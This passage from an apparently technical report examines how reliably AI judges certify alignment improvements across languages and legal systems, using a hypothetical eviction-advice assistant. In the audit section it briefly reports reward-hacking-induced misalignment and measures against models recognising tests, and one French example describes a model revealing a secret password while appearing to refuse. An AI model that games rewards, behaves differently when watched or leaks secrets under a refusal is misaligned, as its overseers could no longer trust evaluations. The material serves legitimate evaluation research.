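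The winning versions only just passed the over-refusal check. GLM's winner had an average over-refusal rating of 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the lower end of its interval was 1.024, exactly the limit. Qwen's winner passed by 0.001. The loss of helpfulness is tiny, but selection tends to favour versions that lose as much as a check allows.

### Checking an audit's judge against people

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) launch post describes audits of 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, the short briefs that tell the auditor what to probe. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models from recognising that they are being tested. Anthropic later handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, saying it wanted people to see the results as neutral. Independence from the laboratories makes the results more credible but doesn't change the judge's error rates.

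In Anthropic's description of the tool, the judge scores every conversation and people review those it rates most concerning. This works well for finding examples of bad behaviour, because reviewers can discard the false alarms. It works less well for measuring improvement, because reviewers see the failures the judge missed only if they also read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag.

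*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example of a more balanced check on audit judges. For each judge, people labelled four transcripts that the judge had flagged, three it had passed and three borderline ones. They did not know the judge's verdict or which model had produced the transcript. The researchers then weighted precision and recall to reflect the full set of audits.

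One judge agreed with the human label on 7 of 10 transcripts, which is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 35% to 93%. Even a judge that agreed on all ten could be wrong a quarter of the time. According to the paper, the check can detect serious miscalibration but can't tightly bound the error rate. The paper also attributes one disagreement to a person misreading the rubric. That may be right, but evaluators who see the verdicts before deciding which disagreements count can explain away real errors. Another rater who hasn't seen the verdict should settle each disagreement.

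The choice of scoring dimensions also affects an audit's result. Petri comes with 173 seed instructions and 38 scoring dimensions. Some of the dimensions, such as how funny the model is, have little to do with alignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used 101 of the seeds and 8 of the dimensions to study how misalignment spreads after a model learns to reward hack. They chose dimensions that were relevant to misalignment and distinguished between models.

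Dropping humour is sensible. Keeping the dimensions that distinguish between models makes a test more sensitive. But if evaluators choose those dimensions using the same scores they report, they will favour ones on which luck or judge errors separated the models. They should choose using other models or earlier data. Several of the eight dimensions also overlap, including "concerning", "disappointing" and "needs attention", so one misread transcript can shift several scores. In this study the eight dimensions made up 80% of the overall misalignment score, and Sonnet 4.6 was again both auditor and judge.

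Human checks help only when people can recognise a failure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object to automating alignment research partly for this reason. As Chen and colleagues summarise the argument, an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets its errors go undetected. Chen and colleagues reply that their own task is comparatively safe because they use benchmarks fixed in advance to determine whether a method works. They accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research.

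The reply is reasonable for failures that a fixed rule can score. When a language model does the scoring, fixing the benchmark in advance stops anyone from changing the test to suit the result, but the judge's errors can still go undetected. People can find those errors in the rental assistant's case, because a housing lawyer can tell whether an answer helps with an unlawful eviction. The developer can have housing lawyers label a random sample of the winning model's answers after all training and selection have finished.

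## Evaluations in one language

An evaluation in English does not show whether the model also improved in other languages, or whether the judge is as accurate in them. These are easy to confuse because a change in either the model's behavior or the judge's accuracy changes the reported failure rate.

Suppose some landlords in England write to the rental assistant in German. English law still applies to their evictions, so only the language changes. A judge with equal error rates on both models reports J times the true change. In English, J is 0.8, as usual. The table compares the English result with three possible German ones.

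| Case | True failure rate | Judge's J | Reported failure rate | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% → 10% | 0.8 | 26% → 18% | 8 points |
| German, weaker judge | 20% → 10% | 0.4 | 28% → 24% | 4 points |
| German, smaller improvement | 20% → 15% | 0.8 | 26% → 22% | 4 points |
| German, only the wording changes | 20% → 20% | 0.8 → 0.4 | 26% → 18% | 8 points |

In the second row, the whole improvement carried over to German, but the judge catches only 60% of German failures and wrongly flags 20% of acceptable answers. The developer would probably conclude that half the improvement was lost, which is true only in the third row. In the fourth row, nothing improved in German, but the whole improvement appears to have carried over because the share of failures the judge catches fell to 50% on the trained model's answers.

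Correcting the German results with the English error rates doesn't help. In the second row, this correction gives failure rates of 22.5% and 17.5%, an improvement of 5 points instead of 10. The developer needs German labels. With 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled acceptable answers, the 95% interval for a J of 0.4 runs from 0.28 to 0.52, which excludes the English value.

### Whether better behaviour carries over

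In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some models are less safe in English than in low-resource languages, for which little training text exists. Developers usually expect the opposite. They tested 61 configurations (models at various sampling settings) on 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten answers to each prompt. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family, were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The Grok configurations complied with 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

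A judge that overlooked Bengali failures could produce the same pattern. If Grok complied equally often in both languages, the judge would have to have missed about 44% of the Bengali failures. That seems unlikely, because the researchers read 300 pairs of answers from the affected configurations and found detailed help in English and short refusals in the other language. Answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request explained little of the gap.

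There is less evidence on the judge, GPT-5.2. Two authors labelled 300 answers, 30 per language. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the authors used Google Translate for other languages. Even if a judge agreed with people on all 30 answers in a language, it could be wrong on almost 10% of other answers in that language. Kappa was 0.80 to 0.83 overall but averaged 0.96 for English. The paper cites these figures as evidence against a bias towards English, but they could equally mean that the judge is better in English, or the raters were worse when they relied on translations.

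Zhang and colleagues also try to separate the causes of unsafe answers with a statistical model:

chance of a safe answer = σ(w × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ turns the result into a probability. θ is the model's general safety and δ its adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ the general difficulty of the language, and τ any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The weight w is larger for prompts that separate safer models from less safe ones more sharply. The formula has no term for the judge. If the judge misses more failures in Bengali, the model will treat Bengali as an easier language and lower γ, so the method can't distinguish the two questions without human labels.

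These comparisons also measure failure rates at only one time, so they don't show how much of an improvement carries over to other languages. The paper cites more direct evidence from *The Language Barrier* (2024), which found that alignment training often helped more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. A developer should therefore expect the actual improvement to be somewhat smaller in low-resource languages, and the judge to be somewhat less accurate.

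### Judges and people in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful comparison of AI judges with people, which comes from a joint test by government AI safety institutes. The institutes put translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people at the institutes then checked its verdicts.

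The judge and the human raters disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay, they disagreed in no more than 5% of cases. Japanese and French are not low-resource languages, so a developer can't assume that a judge will be accurate in every widely used language.

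The ranking reflects more than language, however. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes used them, and the Cantonese and Farsi tests didn't include them. The figures may also mix two kinds of verdict. In French, the judge and the raters agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but less often on whether it was a refusal.

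Most disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often passed these answers. In one French test, a model that had to keep the password "Delta012" secret replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012". The judge accepted this as a refusal. Alignment training that adds warnings could therefore exaggerate the reported improvement by different amounts in different languages.

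A judge can agree with human raters on nearly every answer and still miss most of the unacceptable ones. The raters examined 496 Farsi answers and found 21 that were unacceptable although the English version was acceptable, and six that were unacceptable in both languages. Most of the 21 were safe overall but included an unsafe detail, such as a suggestion to send secret information through a messaging app, and Vij and colleagues report that the judge passed these answers. If it passed all 21, it caught at most 6 of the 27 unacceptable answers (22%), even though those 21 errors affected only 4% of all the answers.

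The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. Given Cantonese prompts, one model replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time, so the test mostly measured how the judge handled English and Mandarin replies. If training makes a model reply in the user's language more often, the judge's error rates may differ between the baseline and the trained model even though the prompts are the same.

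The test used one run per language and few raters, with only one for Farsi, and both models are now old. It is still good evidence that a judge's accuracy can differ between languages, but its percentages shouldn't be used to correct another judge's results.

### Reliability claims borrowed from English

Researchers often use AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings without checking them against trusted labels. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used judges in these settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language. In eight, they did not check the judge directly, and in two they tested only its consistency.

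When researchers check an AI judge against human ratings in at least one language, that language is often English. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only on an existing English benchmark. Another team translated MT-Bench into Arabic and relied on earlier English measurements of agreement between judges and people. A third used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage.

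These choices assume what a multilingual evaluation needs to test, though they are understandable, since labelled English data is free and Nepali raters are harder to find. The review also cites a study of GPT-4 across nine languages, in which the judge tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A safety judge with the same tendency would pass more borderline failures in those languages.

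The review covers only papers published up to November 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for language-technology research. It therefore doesn't show how often AI companies make the same assumption in their own evaluations.

### The same answer in several languages

Testing a judge's consistency is cheaper than collecting labels. Evaluators translate an answer, have the judge grade every version, and count how often the verdict changes. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) did this across 25 languages, using five datasets that already contained the same material in several languages. The datasets covered reading questions, maths problems, translation, summaries and dialogue.

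They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. Their abstract gives an average of about 0.3 for the five judges, but the results in the paper average about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was usually the most consistent judge, and consistency with English was generally higher in European languages than in low-resource ones. For Llama 3.3 70B on maths problems, the kappa between English and Telugu verdicts was only 0.002.

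Neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably made judges more consistent. Qwen 2.5 did not improve steadily from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translations the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. Aya Expanse, trained specifically for many languages, did no better than the general-purpose models. GPT-4o was slightly more consistent when it explained its grades. For yes-or-no verdicts, a majority vote of three open judges was more consistent than the best of the three on only two of the five datasets.

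A judge with a low kappa in this experiment could still be accurate. Every answer was the dataset's own correct answer, so a perfect judge would have passed them all. GPT-3.5 passed 97.7% of the answers to the reading questions with a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o passed 65.6% of the summaries with a kappa of 0.54. These figures imply that GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time and GPT-4o about 79%, so GPT-3.5 was both more accurate and more consistent on its task, despite its lower kappa.

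Fleiss' kappa is low for GPT-3.5 because the judge made few mistakes, and they fell on different items in different languages. Certifying an improvement depends on how often the judge errs in each language, not on whether it errs on the same items. The experiment also included no wrong answers, so it can't show how many failures a judge would miss in any language. Fu and Liu point out that a judge can be consistent because it is wrong in every language.

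### Safety criteria and topics

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on safety. GPT-4o mini answered 300 questions that called for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and another 56 about violence, self-harm or crime. Google Translate turned the English answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges then gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity.

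The researchers report both overlap, the share of matching verdicts, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Overlap and alpha can differ greatly when nearly all verdicts are the same. Suppose a judge grades 300 answers in both English and Hindi, and flags three in English and three others in Hindi. Its verdicts match on 294 answers, an overlap of 98%. Since only 1% of all its verdicts are flags, chance alone would produce disagreement on about 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of answers. The observed disagreement is 2%, so alpha is about −0.01, which means the verdicts agree no more often than they would by chance.

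| Safety verdicts compared | Overlap | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Command A on advice, across six languages | 99% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini on advice, across six languages | 100% | undefined |
| Six judges on advice, in English | 74% | −0.04 |
| Six judges on violence and crime, in English | 92% | 0.60 |

Command A's result resembles the example. GPT-4o mini judged its own answers and gave the same safety verdict on every piece of advice in every language, so its consistency does not show whether it could recognise a failure.

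The disagreement in the third row instead comes from the judges' different definitions of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe because a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other judges passed most of it. A developer can address this kind of disagreement by writing a clearer rule, but that won't fix a judge's inability to understand Telugu.

Topic mattered more than language. When the six judges assessed the safety of advice, alpha was close to zero in all six languages. For violence and crime, it ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. The rental assistant's answers are closer to the regulated advice, so a judge that has proved consistent on violent content may be a poor choice for them. (The published figures for French and Farsi advice are identical on all six criteria, probably because of a copying error.)

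Some of the apparent language effect may just be sensitivity to wording. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues had the judges grade English paraphrases of the advice, most judges' safety verdicts were about as inconsistent as they had been across translations. For Llama 3.3, alpha was 0.49 for paraphrases and 0.51 for translations. But some paraphrases made the advice firmer or more cautious, which could reasonably change a verdict.

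The study has no human labels, so it can't show which of two conflicting verdicts was right. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated a Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but passed the English original, which also lacked one. Making the judge consistent would improve it only if it then gave the correct verdict in both languages.

### Using disagreement to improve a judge

In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) try to make use of conflicts between a judge's verdicts in different languages. The judge translates an item into several languages and grades each version separately. If the verdicts conflict, it receives them all, with its reasons for each, and grades the item again, for up to three rounds. Fu and Lu call this a self-evolving judge, although its underlying model doesn't change.

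They tested it with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions that were each paired with one answer. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Dataset | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Self-evolving judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
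| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (general knowledge) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

Voting across languages helped slightly on three datasets but reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing on the other two. The self-evolving judge improved on all five, and its consistency on Wino-X rose from a kappa of 0.22 to 0.39. Stronger models also gained. On XCOPA, GPT-4.1 rose from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%.

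Part of the gain came just from having the judge reconsider its verdicts. When Qwen reviewed them in only one language, its accuracy reached 60.7% on XCOPA and 68.8% on Wino-X, gains of between 30% and 43% of the full improvement. The remaining improvement suggests that the other languages added useful information.

The method can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in every language. It stops once more than 80% of the pairs of verdicts agree. With four versions of an item, one differing verdict lowers that share to 50%, so the method stops early only when all four verdicts agree, whether or not they are right. In tests with more than three rounds, consistency continued to rise while accuracy fell. Fu and Lu attribute this to the loss of useful disagreement.

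A developer could reasonably try this kind of judge, but the datasets test reasoning and comprehension, not safety. The developer would also have to measure the judge's error rates in each language.

### Translated prompts and native ones

A translated test may leave out questions as people actually ask them. The Farsi prompts in the institutes' test were formal, but native speakers might write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Some translated prompts also kept English names, mixing two languages and scripts in one sentence. A German landlord might likewise use slang, regional expressions or English legal terms that a translator would not choose.

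Translation can also change a prompt's meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of particular prompts in particular languages. But native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases. Poor translation may therefore have little effect on an average over hundreds of prompts but still spoil the results for individual ones.

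The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends prompts written by native speakers because translated benchmarks can miss harms that have no English equivalent. The brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, but the same reason applies to the rental assistant.

Native prompts rarely have exact counterparts in other languages, so evaluators can't tell whether a difference between English and German results comes from the language or from the questions. Translated prompts are therefore useful for explaining why an improvement didn't carry over. Matching prompts across languages matters much less for certification, because the developer compares the baseline and the trained model on the same German prompts.

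### What a claim about several languages needs

For each language in the claim, the developer needs native prompts and a random sample of labelled answers from both models. The sample must include answers in whatever language the models used. The raters should be fluent in the language and know the subject. For the German-speaking landlords in England, that means people who read German and know English housing law. The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating judges separately for each language and cultural context, and reporting results by language instead of as a single score.

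Developers need more human labels where the judge is weaker. With a J of 0.4, the German judge could save at most 13% of the human labels on the baseline's answers and 8% on the trained model's, compared with 53% and 39% in English. To have an 80% chance of certifying the 10-point improvement with a margin of 3 points, the developer would need about 360 German labels per model, even with unlimited judge verdicts and PPI++. Using only human labels would take 400, so the judge would hardly be worth using.

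The developer should also decide before testing which languages the claim will cover. To claim an improvement in all five of five tested languages, the model must pass the test separately in each. Requiring every language to pass doesn't increase the risk of a wrong certificate, but if each has an independent 80% chance of passing, all five will pass only 33% of the time. If the developer tests ten languages and claims an improvement in whichever ones pass, and each test has a 2.5% risk of a wrong claim, the risk of at least one wrong claim can reach 22%. Dividing the permitted risk by ten, to 0.25% per language, keeps the total within 2.5% but requires still more labels.

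## Evaluations in one legal system

An AI judge that is accurate under one country's law can be wrong about the same answers under another's, because advice that is lawful in one country can be unlawful in another. Translating an answer, by contrast, normally doesn't change the correct verdict on it.

### The same answer under two laws

Suppose some of the landlords who write to the rental assistant in English let rooms in Germany, so that only the law differs. One landlord shares a home with a lodger whose notice ran out yesterday. The assistant replies that the landlord can now change the lock on the room but must return the lodger's belongings. To simplify the law in both countries, assume that a landlord in England may do this but a landlord in Germany always needs a court order first. The answer is then acceptable in England and a failure in Germany.

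Suppose also that 200 of the baseline's 1,000 answers help with evictions that are unlawful in both countries, 100 give the lodger advice, and 700 are acceptable in both. The judge assumes English law. It flags 90% of the 200 failures and 10% of everything else. The developer then trains the assistant on English housing law, which replaces 100 of the 200 failures with the lodger advice.

| | Baseline, English law | Trained, English law | Baseline, German law | Trained, German law |
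|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 20% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Reported failure rate | 26% | 18% | 26% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 63% | 37% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The failure rate measured by the judge falls by 8 points under either law, but the assistant has improved by 10 points in England and hasn't improved in Germany. The answers and verdicts are the same in both countries, and only the reference labels differ. The lodger advice counts as a failure under German law, and the judge misses 90% of these failures, so its sensitivity drops.

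Correcting the German results with the English error rates would give a false improvement of 10 points. Labelling only the baseline's answers under German law would be worse, because the correction would then divide the 8 points by a J of 0.53, giving 15. If German law were more permissive than English law on some issue, answers that fail under English law would instead be acceptable under German law, and the judge's false-positive rate would rise.

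A lawyer who knows both systems could list where they differ, and raters would then have to relabel only the answers that involve those differences. This is less work than starting again, but the stored questions came from landlords in England, and landlords in Germany may ask about other things.

### Exam marks and lawful advice

The rental developer needs a judge that can determine whether following an answer would break the law. Most of the evidence is about a different task, grading legal reasoning, where the judge checks whether an answer finds the right rules, applies them to the facts and reaches a sound conclusion.

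These tasks can call for different verdicts. If the assistant tells a landlord to go to court but cites the wrong statute, the advice is safe to follow but would lose marks in an exam. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) reproduces a marking table from the Brazilian bar exam for a question about a convicted person who has died. Candidates earn 0.35 points for concluding that death ends the punishment, 0.20 for giving the principle behind it and 0.10 for citing a suitable article of law. A candidate could therefore earn almost half the marks without the conclusion, which is the part a client would act on.

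Three studies compare automated judges with people who grade legal exams, and a fourth compares them with lawyers who check answers about contracts. None of the four tests a judge on the same answers under two legal systems, so they can show how well a judge does within one system but not whether its error rates change in another.

### A judge that passed what the examiners failed

The largest disagreement comes from Poland, where the National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for the Chamber must write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models each write a judgment on the case from the 2025 exam. The official committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

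| Points | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik (a small Polish model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total out of 100, committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total out of 100, GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Legal provisions out of 30, committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal provisions out of 30, GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Language out of 10, committee | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Language out of 10, GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o passed all three judgments that the committee failed. Its marks were closest to the committee's on language. On legal provisions it gave nearly full marks, although the committee found that the models had cited articles that don't exist and had applied real ones where they didn't fit. GPT-4o also barely distinguished the best judgment from the worst. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments' polished style gave even the committee a favourable first impression, which disappeared on closer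 reading.

Three judgments on a single case are very little evidence. A judge that catches none of three failures could still have a true sensitivity of up to about 70%. GPT-4o was also no longer a leading model in 2025. The committee deducted marks for things that wouldn't matter to someone seeking advice, such as missing signatures, and Claude's ruling received only 30 points even though its outcome was largely correct. The experiment therefore gives no error rate for judging whether advice is lawful, but it shows that a judge can accept invented law even when it has been given the correct analysis.

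### Several judges and several graders

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger comparison on German law, with more answers and newer judges. It covers 15 exam-style cases, each with one solution by a person working alone, one by a person working with AI, and one by a language model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written it. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same marking scheme and had a reference solution.

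The abstract reports a correlation of 0.76 between the judge and the reviewers, and a kappa of 0.60 for their pass-or-fail decisions. Those figures cover only the 30 solutions that people wrote, with or without AI help. On the 15 solutions written by models, the correlation was 0.64 and kappa was 0.40. Alignment evaluations score answers written by models, so the lower figures are the relevant ones, though they are imprecise because they come from only 15 solutions.

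Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace a human reviewer. They compared the judge with each of the five reviewers in turn, checking whether its grades were at least as close to the other four reviewers' grades as that reviewer's were, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. A judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the reviewers.

GPT-5.4-mini won against three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and against none on model-written ones. The small number of model-written solutions made a win harder to establish statistically, but that explains only part of the difference, because the judge did at least as well as the reviewer in 62% of comparisons on human-written solutions and in only 41% on model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues treat even the pass on human-written solutions as promising rather than established.

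GPT-5.4-mini's average grade was within half a point of the reviewers' average for solutions by people and for solutions by models. Other judges were more lenient towards models. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded solutions by people 7 points too high on average and solutions by models 18 points too high. Its severity depends on how a text is written, so it may also grade a baseline model more or less severely than a trained one.

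Five more judges then graded 12 models' solutions to the same cases. Their rankings of the models correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's ranking, but the share of solutions they graded below the pass mark ranged from 12% with Qwen3.5 as the judge to 42% with Claude Opus 4.7. Subtracting each judge's average leniency still left a range of 38% to 54%.

Judges that rank models similarly overall can also disagree about particular pairs. GPT-5.4-mini scored its own solutions an average of 2.5 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, while the other five judges all scored DeepSeek's higher, by 5 to 11 points. With 15 solutions from each model, either chance or self-preference could explain the 2.5-point gap. A developer who certifies an improvement relies on this kind of comparison between two models, and a high rank correlation across 12 models is weak evidence that any one such comparison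 is reliable.

The Brazilian comparison is much smaller. Pires and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with the official examiners on three bar exams, which successful candidates had published.

| Exam | Official score out of 10 | o1's score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 10.00 | 9.80 |
| Civil law | 6.10 | 7.50 |
| Labour law | 8.15 | 8.15 |

The totals in labour law are identical only because errors on individual parts cancelled out. For example, o1 gave 0.4 points too many for the legal essay and 0.6 too few for one of the questions. Three exams are too few to establish the strong correlation claimed in the abstract. The pass mark is 6, so all three candidates had passed, and the comparison doesn't test whether o1 can identify a failing exam. If o1 overmarked a failing exam by as much as it did the civil law exam, it would pass anyone with at least 4.6 points.

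People also wrote all three exams. With o1 as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 21 exams in the benchmark, but Pires and colleagues acknowledge that official examiners might grade the models' answers differently.

### Writing the law into the instructions

The judge in the lodger example failed because it assumed English law. The developer can tell the judge that the room is in Germany and that a German landlord needs a court order. This removes one cause of error with almost no effort, but the judge's verdict is then only as accurate as the rule it is given. Someone has to find the rule that governs each question, state its exceptions and keep it up to date. If the law changes between the two measurements, the developer has to apply the same version to both models, or the effect of the new law will look like a change in the assistant.

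A judge may also fail to apply a rule it has been given, as GPT-4o did in Poland. All three exam studies supplied a reference solution, so they can't show how much having one helps. In *BenGER*, some of the disagreements between the judge and the reviewers were over solutions that reached their result differently from the reference. A reference solution can therefore lead a judge to wrongly flag a defensible answer. Someone also has to write a new one for each question and each legal system.

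*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) goes furthest in building a legal test into an automated judge. Its framework, PSALM, compares a model's text with a protected literary work under EU copyright law, which can prohibit copying a work's expression even when no sentence is identical. It is also the closest of these studies to judging a model's conduct, because its underlying question is whether the output infringes someone's rights.

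PSALM has ten evaluators. Some measure similarity in features such as narrative voice, characters and plot. Others check for exceptions, including parody, pastiche and quotation, because a very similar text may still be lawful. Each evaluator divides its legal concept into smaller questions. One question about writing style asks the judge to compare vocabulary, word length and formality, ignoring content, and to choose one of five levels of similarity. A further step combines the answers into a verdict.

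Writing the test out in this way lets a lawyer see what the judge is asked and object to a particular step. It also shows how much would have to change for use in another legal system. Scharrenberg and Sun contrast the EU's defined exceptions with the more flexible "fair use" doctrine of common-law countries. A developer applying PSALM under American law could probably keep many of the questions about similarity, but would have to replace those about exceptions. The same text could receive the same similarity scores but a different verdict.

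PSALM scored text from Llama 3.2 models as more similar to a set of historical Dutch literary works after the researchers trained the models on those works, and less similar after a procedure meant to make the models forget them. This suggests that the scores respond to real changes in the text. It doesn't show that a high score means infringement, and Scharrenberg and Sun say legal experts still need to validate that link. A developer could use PSALM to find outputs for a lawyer to read, but not to certify that a model infringes copyright less often.

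### Checking one statement at a time

Smaller questions are easier for a judge to answer. In the Polish study, GPT-4.1 extracted formal details such as filing dates and fees from 101 cases with an average accuracy of about 98%, although its own judgment received no marks for legal provisions. (Only 4% of the appeals in that set were late, so the high average says little about whether a model would catch a late one.)

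Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, apply this idea to answers about contracts, after asking four lawyers how they review such work. Their judge splits an answer into separate statements and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It also lists important points that the answer left out. The score for correctness is

correct statements / (correct statements + incorrect statements).

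The researchers work for Robin AI, a legal AI company, and Amazon Web Services. On Robin AI's own set of roughly 1,000 contract questions, LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated only weakly with the lawyers' scores, at 0.26. On 170 answers about contracts from LegalBench, a public benchmark, the correlation was 0.70. For two ready-made judging methods that assessed correctness, it was at most 0.08 on either set.

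The 0.70 probably overstates how well the method works. The models made few mistakes on LegalBench, so the researchers wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong answers themselves, and such errors may be easier to spot than a model's own. LeMAJ's score matched the lawyers' on 88% of the 170 answers. A judge that marked every answer fully correct might have done about as well, because nearly all of the other 150 answers were correct.

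Splitting answers into statements also helped people agree. Two lawyers agreed on 77% of answers when they gave each one a single grade for correctness, and on 88% when they labelled the statements one by one. For relevance, agreement barely changed, from 53% to 54%. The method seems to help when people have overlooked something, but not when they disagree about what matters.

LeMAJ checks statements against a contract that the judge can read, but whether advice is lawful depends on statutes and court decisions outside the contract. For example, the assistant might correctly report that a lease lets the landlord enter without notice, even though the country's law makes that clause void.

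The score is also unsuitable for measuring failures, because an answer with nine correct statements and one instruction to carry out an unlawful eviction would score 0.9. The developer could instead count an answer as a failure if any statement is unlawful, but each statement would then add another chance of a false flag, as each repeated attempt at one request does.

### When lawyers disagree

Local lawyers are the obvious choice to provide the reference labels, since they know which rules apply and may notice when a cited article doesn't exist. But they often disagree. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution were an average of 24 points apart on a 100-point scale. Nagl and colleagues also cite a German study by Clemens Hufeld (2024), in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The average gap between the highest and lowest grade for an exam was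 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

Averaging several grades makes the reference more reliable. In *BenGER*, a single reviewer's grade had a reliability of 0.63, where 1 is perfect, and the average of three reviewers' grades had a reliability of 0.84. By the standard formula, the average of five would reach about 0.9. The reviewers were at roughly the level of Germany's first state law exam, so experienced lawyers might agree more often.

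More raters can't settle a question that the law leaves open, such as whether a landlord may treat a flat as abandoned after a month without word from the tenant. Asking each lawyer for every verdict they would accept, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, at least separates answers to open questions from answers that one lawyer misjudged.

The developer then has to decide how to count the disputed answers, and this choice can determine whether the assistant counts as improved. Suppose lawyers agree that 18% of the baseline's answers are failures and dispute another 4%. For the trained model, 8% are clear failures and 12% are disputed. If disputed answers count as acceptable, the failure rate falls by 10 points. If they count as failures, it falls by only 2 points, from 22% to 20%, which is less than the developer's 3-point margin.

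Training could well have this effect, because a model that learns to avoid clearly unlawful advice may give more advice that is only arguably lawful. The developer should therefore choose how to count disputed answers before seeing the results, or certify the improvement only if it exceeds the margin under both ways of counting them.

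## From one setting to a broader claim

Nobody can test an assistant in every setting where people will use it, so a claim about all of its use depends partly on untested settings. A developer can sometimes calculate the improvement in an untested setting from results in a tested one. Otherwise, the developer can at least work out how much the untested settings could change the overall result.

### When an improvement carries over

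Suppose the rental assistant's test questions cover three topics, and training helped far more with some than with others. A company that rents out student rooms in England wants to use the assistant, and its staff mostly ask about cutting off tenants' heating or electricity.

| Topic | Baseline failure rate | Trained failure rate | Improvement | Share of test questions | Share of the company's questions |
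|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing locks | 24% | 8% | 16 points | 50% | 10% |
| Removing belongings | 20% | 14% | 6 points | 30% | 30% |
| Cutting off utilities | 10% | 9% | 1 point | 20% | 60% |

On the test questions, the average improvement is 0.5 × 16 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 10 points. If the improvement depends only on the topic, the company can expect 0.1 × 16 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 4 points. In general,

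improvement in the new setting = Σ q(x) × D(x),

where x is a combination of features, D(x) is the improvement on questions with those features, and q(x) is their share of the questions in the new setting.

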